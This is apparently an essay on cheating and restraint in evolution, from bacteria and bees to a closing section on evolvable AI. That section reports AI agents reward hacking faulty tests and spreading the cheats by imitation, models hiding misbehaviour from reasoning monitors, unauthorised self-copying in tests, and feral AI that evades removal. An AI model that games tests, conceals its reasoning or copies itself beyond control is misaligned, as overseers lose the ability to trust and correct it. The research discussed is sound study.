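When only wrinkly cells passed to the next generation, the lines improved because their cells grew better, whereas lines that passed on smooth cells improved even as the number of cells in each mat declined. Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that the group's success had separated from that of its cells, as theory predicts for a major evolutionary transition. In terms of Price's equation, selection between groups had begun to outweigh selection within them.

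The improvement in the smooth-cell lines was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.039), and the number of cells in a mat is a rough measure of how well cells do. The stronger evidence is that a line's success depended on how readily it switched between the two types rather than on how well its individual cells competed.

The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in the gene *mutS* had raised its mutation rate, especially where the DNA letter G repeats. A run of seven Gs lies in *wspR*, a gene that can turn on the wrinkly form. Gaining an eighth G turned the gene off and made the cell smooth, and losing it turned the gene back on. When the team restored the original *mutS*, the line switched much less reliably. The *mutS* mutation arose in only one of the 120 lines but spread to all eight places in its population.

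This experiment is closer to AI training than most of biology is, because people chose the selection criterion. The researchers required each line to complete both stages, and the bacteria met that requirement by evolving a high mutation rate, which nobody had designed. But they did become better at what the researchers had selected for. Someone would have to test them under new conditions to find out whether they would fail there, as humans do when judged by reproductive fitness.

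### Snowflake yeast and the one-cell bottleneck

Snowflake yeast developed a group life cycle without researchers moving it between stages by hand, as Hammerschmidt and colleagues had to do with their bacteria. It evolved from ordinary single-celled yeast when researchers repeatedly kept the cells that sank fastest, which favoured clusters. Daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so a cluster grows in branches. As the cells become crowded, strain builds until a branch breaks off and forms a new cluster. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on multicellularity, Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron cite this yeast as evidence that growth and simple breakage are enough to start a life cycle.

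Every cell in a detached branch descends from the cell at its base, so the new cluster has passed through a genetic bottleneck of one cell, even if it contains many. Any mutation that arose before that base cell is therefore in all of the cluster's cells or in none.

Suppose 1% of the cells in a group are cheaters. If each new group starts from one cell, 1% of the new groups consist entirely of cheaters, and the rest have none. The all-cheater groups do badly because they have no cooperators to exploit. If each new group starts from 100 cells chosen at random, 63% of the groups include at least one cheater, nearly always surrounded by cooperators. A narrow bottleneck thus turns differences within groups into differences between groups, and selection between groups works against cheaters.

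Bottlenecks may not have evolved to control cheating. Nedelcu and May, in *Group maintenance in clonal multicellularity*, point out that any sexual species has to pass through a single cell, the fertilized egg, whether or not cheating is a problem. A one-cell stage may also let an organism produce more offspring. In one experiment, a single-celled green alga evolved multicellular groups that reproduced through single cells before any conflict had arisen within the groups. The control over cheating may have been a useful accident, like the effect of polyandry on the *t* haplotype in the Zurich barn.

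A severe bottleneck favours some kinds of cooperation more than others. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) evolved *Myxococcus* under severe and mild bottlenecks while selecting for four cooperative activities: growth, hunting, forming spores in fruiting bodies, and germination. Under severe bottlenecks, selection favoured only growth and the formation of fruiting bodies.

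### When cheaters help cooperators survive

The smooth cells in the mats helped their group because the researchers had set up the experiment so that the group could reproduce only through them. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which cheaters instead help because they make the whole population grow.

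In the model, individuals live in groups with a fixed maximum size. Cooperators reproduce more slowly than cheaters, whoever else is in the group. When a group is full, it splits in two and divides its members at random. Groups also die, and in the main version of the model, groups with relatively many cooperators are less likely to die.

The important assumption is that at most one group dies in each time step, with a probability that doesn't depend on the number of groups. If that probability is 10%, each group's average risk per step is 1% when there are ten groups and 0.1% when there are a hundred. Cheaters fill their groups quickly, so those groups split sooner, which increases the number of groups. This lowers the risk for every group, including those with many cooperators.

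Under these conditions, making the cooperators' contribution more valuable prevented the population's extinction only if the cheaters also reproduced faster. When a group's chance of survival depended only on its own members, cooperators no longer did better in the presence of cheaters.

Babajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of deaths is unrealistic, but a weaker version of the assumption may be common. In a biofilm, a layer of bacteria stuck to a surface, predators and antibiotics mainly reach the outer cells, which make up a smaller share of the film as it grows. They simulated such a film without fixing the number of deaths and again found that cheaters helped cooperation become established.

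Unlike the cheaters that ruined Fiegna and Velicer's populations, these cheaters can reproduce well without cooperators. An obligate cheater in *Myxococcus* reduces the number of surviving cells as it spreads, so it cannot protect cooperators by making the population larger.

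## Honeybee workers that destroy each other's eggs

Honeybee workers police each other as part of ordinary colony life, whereas policing in *Myxococcus* evolved during a laboratory experiment. A colony has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, nearly all of them her daughters. The workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and a few lay eggs. Other workers eat most of these eggs within hours. How closely the bees are related determines whether a worker's genes benefit when she lays eggs or when she eats another worker's.

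### Sons, brothers and nephews

Bees, ants and wasps are haplodiploid. Females develop from fertilized eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males develop from unfertilized eggs and have a single set, from their mother. A worker that has never mated can therefore have sons. Because a male has only one set to pass on, all his daughters inherit the same genes from him.

The chance that a male inherited a particular copy of a gene that a worker carries depends on whose son he is.

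- Her own son has it with a chance of 1/2.
- The queen's son is the worker's brother. Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and her brother got the same copy of each of these with a chance of 1/2, so the total is 1/4.
- A full sister certainly has the copy if it came from their father, and has it with a chance of 1/2 if it came from the queen. That makes 3/4, and her son gets half of this, or 3/8.
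- A half-sister has a different father and can share the copy only through the queen. Her chance is 1/4, and her son's is 1/8.

If the queen mates with *n* males that father equal numbers of workers, a fraction 1/*n* of the other workers are full sisters. The average relatedness to another worker's son is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{3}{8}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{8}=\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{4n}$$

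| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | To another worker's son | To the queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When the queen has mated with more than two males, workers are more closely related to her sons than to each other's. A worker that eats another worker's egg then helps her own gene variants spread if the colony raises a son of the queen instead. But she is still most closely related to her own sons, at 1/2, so selection among workers can favour both laying eggs and eating other workers' eggs. Both behaviours therefore differ from contraception in humans, which selection does not favour.

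### How quickly the eggs disappear

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so workers are expected to police each other. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) and found that workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (Visscher, 1996) reports that fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs escaped policing.

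The 1989 experiments gave colonies eggs from elsewhere, so they did not show how often workers lay in an undisturbed colony. Visscher measured this in four full-sized colonies. Each queen had a rare form of an enzyme, and most of her workers also had a second form, inherited from their fathers. For its first day, an egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so any egg with a form the queen lacked must have been laid by a worker. Visscher put combs of male-sized cells into the hives and collected the eggs after either 2 hours or 16 hours overnight.

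Of the 413 eggs in the two-hour collections, 8 could not have been the queen's. The overnight collections had only 4 such eggs out of 1,549, presumably because workers had more time to remove them. To measure the rate of removal, Visscher placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. About 2.6% of the remaining eggs disappeared each minute, so half were gone in under half an hour.

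From these figures, and allowing for worker-laid eggs that looked like the queen's, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs. The estimate depends on only 12 identified eggs, and anything from 4% to 14% would fit the data. Only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son, though the share can reach about 6% while colonies are swarming. If workers lay 7% of male eggs but produce only 1 in 1,000 adult males, a queen-laid male egg is roughly 80 times as likely as a worker-laid one to become an adult.

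Worker-laid eggs that survive at first must become safer with time, because if workers kept removing them at 2.6% a minute for the three days before hatching, effectively none would hatch. Workers also do not distinguish their sisters' larvae from the queen's, so a worker's son that survives the egg stage is no longer policed.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in their 2008 review *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject the idea that workers are just clearing out eggs that would not have hatched. Honeybees leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and colonies that lose their queen usually raise a large batch of sons from workers' eggs.

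### Why so few workers try

Only about 1 worker in 10,000 lays eggs while the queen is present, which is three or four bees in a typical colony. When other workers eat an egg, the worker that laid it is unharmed and can lay another. But she loses most of what she could gain by laying, and the colony still loses the work she would otherwise have done. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call the resulting restraint "acquiescence" in *When Resistance Is Useless*.

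Ratnieks and Wenseleers use Hamilton's rule to calculate how many workers would lay eggs without policing, which we need to know to tell how much of the workers' restraint comes from policing. Suppose a colony has *e* workers that only lay eggs and *w* workers that do all the work. Let *r* be the relatedness between workers. Without policing, most males in a large colony will be workers' sons. Males then contribute more to later generations, which doubles the value of each relationship to a male. A worker's own son therefore counts as 1 and another worker's son as *r*.

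A worker that starts laying has a chance of about 1/*e* of replacing an average male with her own son, a gain of 1 − *r*. She also makes the colony less productive by a fraction 1/*w*, which costs her sisters and nephews worth 2*r*. The number of layers stops growing when the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{1-r}{e}=\frac{2r}{w}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{e}{e+w}=\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With a singly mated queen, *r* is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay eggs. With two mates, 33% should, and with ten, 54%. Relatedness alone therefore predicts that about half of honeybee workers lay eggs, thousands of times more than actually do.

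Queenless colonies offer a rough test of policing's effect, because they stop policing and raise a last batch of males before they die out. About 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs in these colonies, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002) cite a lower range, with 5% to 24% of workers activating their ovaries. They also point out that a queen and brood inhibit workers' ovaries. Losing the queen therefore changes more than policing, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of policing alone.

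Comparing species at least partly avoids that problem. In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp, all in colonies with queens. The more effectively a species killed worker-laid eggs, the fewer of its workers laid any.

The same data also help separate the effect of deterrence from that of relatedness. In queenless colonies, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but the pattern was reversed in colonies with a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers call this paradoxical, but it makes sense if policing affects egg-laying more than relatedness does and tends to be weaker where workers are close relatives. Ten species is a small sample, and the correlations could reflect some other difference between them.

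The deterrence works through natural selection over generations, so a worker does not have to foresee that her sisters will eat her eggs. If laying rarely produces a son, gene variants that make workers lay eggs become rarer, because the harm from neglected work outweighs the benefit of the few sons. Some ants also deter laying more directly, by attacking egg-laying workers until their ovaries shrink.

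Adult honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens. A female larva would usually spread her genes better as a queen than as a worker. By a similar calculation, 56% of honeybee larvae should develop into queens if they could choose, but only about 0.01% do, because the workers give the rest too little food. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot control development by feeding. The predicted share of queens is 20%, and up to 20% of females do become queens. Colonies need only one or two queens a year, and workers kill the surplus.

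I find no such clear case for egg-laying, but the *Melipona* result makes it more plausible that honeybee workers are restrained by each other rather than by close kinship.

### Why workers police at all

Deterrence explains why few workers lay eggs, but not what a worker gains by eating other workers' eggs. The relatedness calculation gives one answer for species whose queens mate with several males. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the calculation's prediction on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet workers' sons made up less than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43.

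Hammond and Keller instead favour the explanation that policing makes the colony more efficient. Egg-laying workers spend time fighting over rank instead of gathering food, and together they lay more male eggs than the colony can raise. If this reduces the number of relatives the colony produces, every worker loses, however many males the queen mated with.

A larger analysis by Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find the link. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters. But even 14% is low for species in which relatedness gives workers no reason to police. European hornet workers, for example, police even though their queens mate with only one male. Efficiency probably explains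 part of this, and in some species the workers that eat eggs also lay their own, so they may be removing competitors.

### The Cape honeybee

In the Cape honeybee, from the far south of South Africa, a worker can have daughters without mating. Two of the nuclei produced by meiosis fuse, so the egg has two sets of chromosomes and develops into a daughter that is nearly a clone of her mother. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that this fusion happens in over 99% of the eggs that Cape workers lay, compared with under 1% in other honeybees.

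This removes the relatedness benefit of policing. A worker is as closely related to another worker's clone as to that worker, which is on average how closely she is related to the queen's daughters. If relatedness were the only reason to police, Cape workers should have stopped. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks (2003) found in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs* that these workers still police, which again suggests some other benefit.

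Their policing seems to be weaker, though, and a worker has much more to gain by evading it, because her clone could become the next queen. Jordan, Allsopp and colleagues (2007), in *Cheating honeybee workers produce royal offspring*, traced the mothers of 39 developing queens from seven colonies. Twenty-three were the offspring of workers, eight from the colony's own workers and 15 from workers that had entered from other colonies. That proportion may not be typical, because most of the workers' offspring came from just two colonies, and the team had swapped queens or brood between most of the colonies to tell the mothers apart.

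One Cape lineage, descended from a single worker, has gone much further and parasitizes colonies of another subspecies, the African honeybee *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Beekeepers moved Cape bees north into that subspecies' range in 1990. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and colleagues, 2002) describes how Cape workers entered African colonies, activated their ovaries while the host queen was still there, and laid eggs that the host workers did not remove.

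The host queen eventually disappears, and the colony dies. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the clone has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres and destroys thousands of colonies a year, although the hosts have some resistance. Like the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, the clone began in one individual and survives the death of each host by moving to another.

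Producing several of the queen's chemical signals helps the parasitic Cape workers succeed, because host workers treat them as queens. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* suggests that such cheating would be harder in the common wasp, where one hormone appears to control both a female's fertility and the signals on her eggs. A worker that made her eggs smell like a queen's might therefore also reveal that she was laying. Selection could in principle separate the hormone's two effects, as with the cyanide defence in *Pseudomonas*.

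Other bees evade policing without mimicry. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee queens eat their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

### Singly mated queens and the origin of colonies

Policing keeps honeybee workers from reproducing today, but it may have had little to do with why their ancestors began to help. Biologists call a species eusocial if some of its members specialise in helping others reproduce. In *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008), Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues collected data on the number of males each female mates with in 267 eusocial species of bees, wasps and ants. They then used a family tree of these species to work out how their ancestors most likely mated. In all eight independent origins of eusociality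 that they could examine, the ancestral females mated with a single male, and mating with several males evolved later.

Single mating matters because it makes siblings as valuable as offspring. A female is related to her full sisters by 3/4 and to her brothers by 1/4. The average is 1/2, the same as her relatedness to her own sons and daughters, so natural selection favors helping her mother if this adds even slightly more than one sibling for each offspring she gives up. If her mother has mated with two males, the average falls to 3/8 and she has to add more than 1.33 siblings. With ten males, she has to add more than 1.8.

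In those first colonies, workers would have been more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gave them no reason to destroy each other's eggs. They could still have done it to make the colony more efficient, and a queen always gains by replacing her daughters' sons with her own. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion of any kind started eusociality. Most of the coercive behaviour that biologists observe makes sense only in an existing colony.

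The biologist E. O. Wilson had argued that close relatedness was a consequence of eusociality rather than a cause. In Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that Hughes and colleagues had left out many lineages that never became eusocial. His objection is reasonable, because if most solitary bees and wasps also mate once, single mating cannot explain why only some of them formed colonies. Single mating could still be necessary for eusociality, which is closer to how the biologist Andrew Bourke interpreted the study.

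The study also found that queens mate with more than about two males only in lineages whose workers can no longer mate, which supports that reading. Those workers lost the ability before multiple mating evolved or at about the same time, so they could not leave to found their own colonies when relatedness in the colony fell.

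## Populations of AI systems as a possible case: the dispute over evolvable AI

Cheating amoebae and egg-laying bees belong to populations whose members leave different numbers of descendants. Some biologists think AI systems could soon form such populations too. Selection would then act on whole AI systems, whereas within a single training run at most behaviours compete.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

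The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. None of them requires DNA. Four kinds of AI product might meet these conditions: the models companies release, the versions other people make by training a model further (fine-tuning), the written instructions given to models (prompts), and agents, which are models that act through tools such as web browsers.

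| Candidate | Source of variation | What successors inherit | What determines the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Redesign and retraining by developers | Code, data and sometimes parameters | Developers' decisions, guided by tests and sales |
| Fine-tuned models | Further training or merging by users | Most of what the original had learned | How many people use the model or build on it |
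| Prompts | Rewording by people or programs | Text | Test scores and popularity |
| Agents | Different notes, memories and tools | Any of these that outlast a session | Decisions by people or programs to start more |

Copying and variation both occur among AI systems, but often not in the same population. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If such agents all use one model, they are many copies with almost no inherited differences. Successive model releases differ much more, but there are few of them, and engineers redesign them in large steps and borrow ideas from competitors.

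Fine-tuned models come closest to a biological population, because anyone can download an open model, alter it and pass it on. People can also merge two models, which is something like genetic recombination, a process gradient descent lacks. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* reports that merging a model specialized in mathematics with a model trained to act as an agent produced one that was good at both.

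Biologists disagree about whether AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Rob Brooks writes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that modern systems do, since people copy them, they vary, and some variants are more likely to be reused. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as persisting without descent, because developers keep updating them and they do not reproduce independently. The two use different units, with Brooks counting every copied and altered model and Rainey following one system through its updates.

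Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each system in use for five properties: whether it can start new copies by itself; whether its prompts, memories or tools persist from one copy to the next; whether these can change along the way; whether anything favours some variants over others; and whether the system can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers. Checking each system is more useful than judging AI in general, because a chatbot and a self-modifying agent could get very different results.

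### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with domestication

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that companies and armed forces will compete by adopting whichever AI agents work best, and that this will favour selfish agents. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it tends to do better. Competitors then copy it, and law-breaking agents become common even if hardly anyone wanted them.

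Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Taking over a person's job often meets this definition, so even a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper may be selfish. The conclusion that selection favours selfish AI is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The stronger claim, that selection favours deception and power-seeking, depends on cases like that of the two agents.

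In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions hold for dog breeding as well as for evolution in the wild, but the evidence that selection produces ruthless creatures comes from the wild. Breeders have made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they think AI systems meet this definition. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality.

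Market competition does not worry them much either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

But a plane crash is public, whereas customers may not find out that an agent breaks the law and hides it, and a company that profits from the agent has little reason to look. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* attributes the harm in such cases to human aims, such as profit, rather than to blind evolution. That is a fair account of who is responsible, but the law-breaking agents would still spread. Human control over copying protects people only from traits that whoever selects the agents can detect and wants to remove.

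### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. Szathmáry helped create the theory of major evolutionary transitions. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by natural selection. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

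Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from simulations such as Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either. The programs stayed inside a closed computer environment.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and that scores on those tests largely determine which agents have offspring. This seems to describe the system correctly, but breeders can still get traits they never asked for, such as the high mutation rate that evolved in the bacterial mat experiment.

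The trio also doubt that dogs and cattle are good precedents, because farmers select animals for traits such as milk or coat colour, which hardly affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect it. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay people and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so people's control over it is weak evidence that they could control an agent that can write and run code.

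Another of their objections is that nobody controls the copying of open models. Companies may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without a central plan. Many breeders with different aims would select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI systems come to seek power. This is a good reply to the fear that they all will, but it is less reassuring if a single dangerous variety is enough to cause a disaster.

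Both sides agree that if AI systems began copying themselves outside human control, or "went feral" as escaped farm animals do, attempts to remove them would select for the ones that are hardest to remove. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare variant, and the survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round, so a variant that starts as one copy in a thousand makes up half the population after three rounds.

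Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point but will not end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But it can happen, as shown by the *Myxococcus* populations that cheaters ruined in the laboratory. Examples from nature also understate the danger to hosts, because the parasites and hosts available for study are mostly pairs in which the host survived.

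### The July 2026 exchange

*PNAS* published a short comment by Boudry, with a reply, in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and cannot test for every rare failure. For example, suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000.

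Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, since for thousands of years they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but a farmer who misjudged one animal did not have millions of identical copies of it at work the next day, as an AI developer might.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to become able to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear deceptive, because they imitate text by people who deceive. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a model in use isn't copied more for fooling people. Training can still favour deception, even though the models leave no offspring. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which penalising models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning led them to conceal it.

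AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in tests. Müller and colleagues say this copying did not result from evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Boudry had stressed how different AI is from the coronavirus behind COVID-19, whose ancestors had evolved in wild animals for a very long time. This difference is less reassuring than it looks, because a virus can only gain the ability to spread by evolving it, while an AI system can learn during training to break into computers.

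Each side accepts many of the other's points. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, that developers may understand their systems as poorly as early breeders understood their animals, and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues accept that breeding differs from blind evolution, and that AI may be taking only its first steps towards blind evolution.

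The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is and how much to give up to avoid it. Müller and colleagues want policy to follow the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. A ban on self-replicating agents would sacrifice little enough for both sides to accept. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and complete. It is hard to see how open models could continue under such control.

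### When selection could favour helpful AI

The exchange leaves out the possibility that selection without a breeder might favour AI systems that help people. Lo and Zhao examine this possibility with a mathematical model in which lineages of AI systems compete. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to replicate. Benefits to humanity as a whole don't favour the aligned copies, because rival lineages enjoy them too. But helping works as insurance for a lineage if people restart helpful systems sooner than others after a breakdown.

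A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. In a normal period, a self-directed copy becomes two and an aligned copy remains one. In one period out of five, a fault shuts down the whole lineage, and people restart only the aligned copies. If a fraction *f* of the copies are aligned, the lineage multiplies by 2 − *f* in normal periods and by *f* in the others, so its average growth per period is

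$$(2-f)^{0.8}\,f^{\,0.2}$$

The lineage's long-run growth is highest, at about 21% per period, when 40% of its copies are aligned. A fully aligned lineage never grows, and a fully self-directed one dies in the first breakdown. This result depends on people telling the two kinds apart. If they restart self-directed copies even a third as often as aligned ones, growth is highest with no aligned copies.

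Lo and Zhao find a similar threshold in their full model, and another for systems that can restart themselves and so no longer need the insurance. They also show that selection can favour some help for people, but too little for humanity to survive. They assume that copies inherit a tendency to help and that only selection changes it. Neither assumption is safe while developers can retrain an entire lineage, so the model applies mainly to a future in which developers no longer do this.

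### Could people and AI become one individual?

Paul Rainey, who co-authored the bacterial mat study, and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* in September 2025 whether people and AI could together become a single evolving individual, as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. In the future they imagine, people would provide reproduction and energy and AI would handle information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

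Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways this might begin. In the first, AI systems don't reproduce but affect which people have the most children, for instance by influencing whom they meet. This affects human evolution but creates no new individual. In the second, AI systems evolve as separate lineages and form partnerships with people, much as symbiotic species do. In the third, children receive AI systems with contents copied from their parents' systems. Combinations of a person and their AI would then vary, reproduce and pass on their joint traits, so selection could act on them.

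Rainey thinks companies might come to reproduce too. Companies compete but do not normally have offspring. If an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy it into a new company and hire new staff to work with it.

Hochberg has said that such a transition would not necessarily be threatening. But in a later paper, Rainey suggests that people could end up like mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Selection on the combination of people and AI would not favour people for having come first. An AI system could therefore serve that combination well without serving people.

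The third route faces an obstacle because AI systems are replaced much faster than human generations. A human generation takes decades, and an AI system given to a child would probably be obsolete long before that child had children. Selection could act on the human and the AI together only if something in the AI's stored contents lasted through all the replacements and affected how many children people had. Brooks, too, cautions that the trends people cite, such as growing complexity and teams of agents, also occur in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition.

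### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

These arguments are mostly about the future, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads among existing agents, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so an honest solution always failed that test. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer, and told agents to report an impossible task.

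When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% in one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

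An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but when it came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Cheating spread because agents saw a trick and imitated it, not through selection as a gene variant can. Cheaters left no more successors than honest agents did, because every position in the network had exactly one agent in each round, whether or not the previous one had cheated. The covariance term in Price's equation is therefore zero, and the whole rise of 19 percentage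 points comes from the other term, the change between an agent and its successor.

Imitation can also spread a habit that brings no advantage, as it did when agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Selection would have made those cheats rarer. Even broader definitions of selection don't change this. Simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* support the idea that units can evolve without offspring, but the environment still has to favour some units over others, for example by letting them last longer, which it did not do for Vaid's cheating agents.

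Hendrycks would apply a different test, because on his account imitation is enough for a trait to pass from one AI system to the next. His account works better if the unit of selection is the cheat itself. Agents copied an accepted cheat more often than a rejected one, so some versions left more copies. But the cheat did not spread far. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

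The models' parameters never changed, so each new agent began as honest or dishonest as the last. That would be different if developers trained the next model on accepted work. Only cheats passed this faulty test, so the training data would contain only cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Vaid also leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it got into training data.

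## What keeps parts in line across the cases

Biology has a much longer record of cheating and restraint than experiments with AI agents do. The table compares the main biological cases.

| Part | How it can gain alone | Who loses | What restrains it | How well the restraint works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype in mice | Disables rival sperm | Embryos with two copies; sterile sons | Deaths of those embryos; sperm competition | Keeps carriers at 0–30% of mice, against a predicted two thirds |
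| Segregation Distorter in flies | Kills rival sperm | Carrier males, which can lose half their offspring | Suppressor genes; harm to carriers | Keeps it below 10% in most populations |
| P element in flies | Copies itself to new sites | Flies with damaged ovaries or testes | Small RNAs that silence it | Well, but only after it has multiplied |
| Male-killing *Wolbachia* in butterflies | Kills sons, which cannot pass it on | Sons, and the genes they would have passed on | A suppressor gene | Fully in Samoa, after at least a century without it |
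| Male-sterility genes in plant mitochondria | Turn hermaphrodites into females with more seeds | Nuclear genes, which lose their route through pollen | Restorer genes | Fully in some species, partly in others |
| Defective mitochondrial DNA in worms | Multiplies faster than normal copies | The worm, which lays a third fewer eggs | Selection between worms | Well when carriers compete with ordinary worms |
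| Cancer cells | Divide without the usual controls | The body | Cell death, DNA repair, the immune system | Well in youth, less well later |
| Cheating amoebae and soil bacteria | Form more than their share of spores | Cooperating cells, then the whole group | Grouping with relatives; evolved resistance | Well in the wild, often badly in mixed laboratory populations |
| Egg-laying honeybee workers | Have sons of their own | The queen and the other workers | Workers that eat the eggs | Very well, except against the Cape clone |

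### Major transitions

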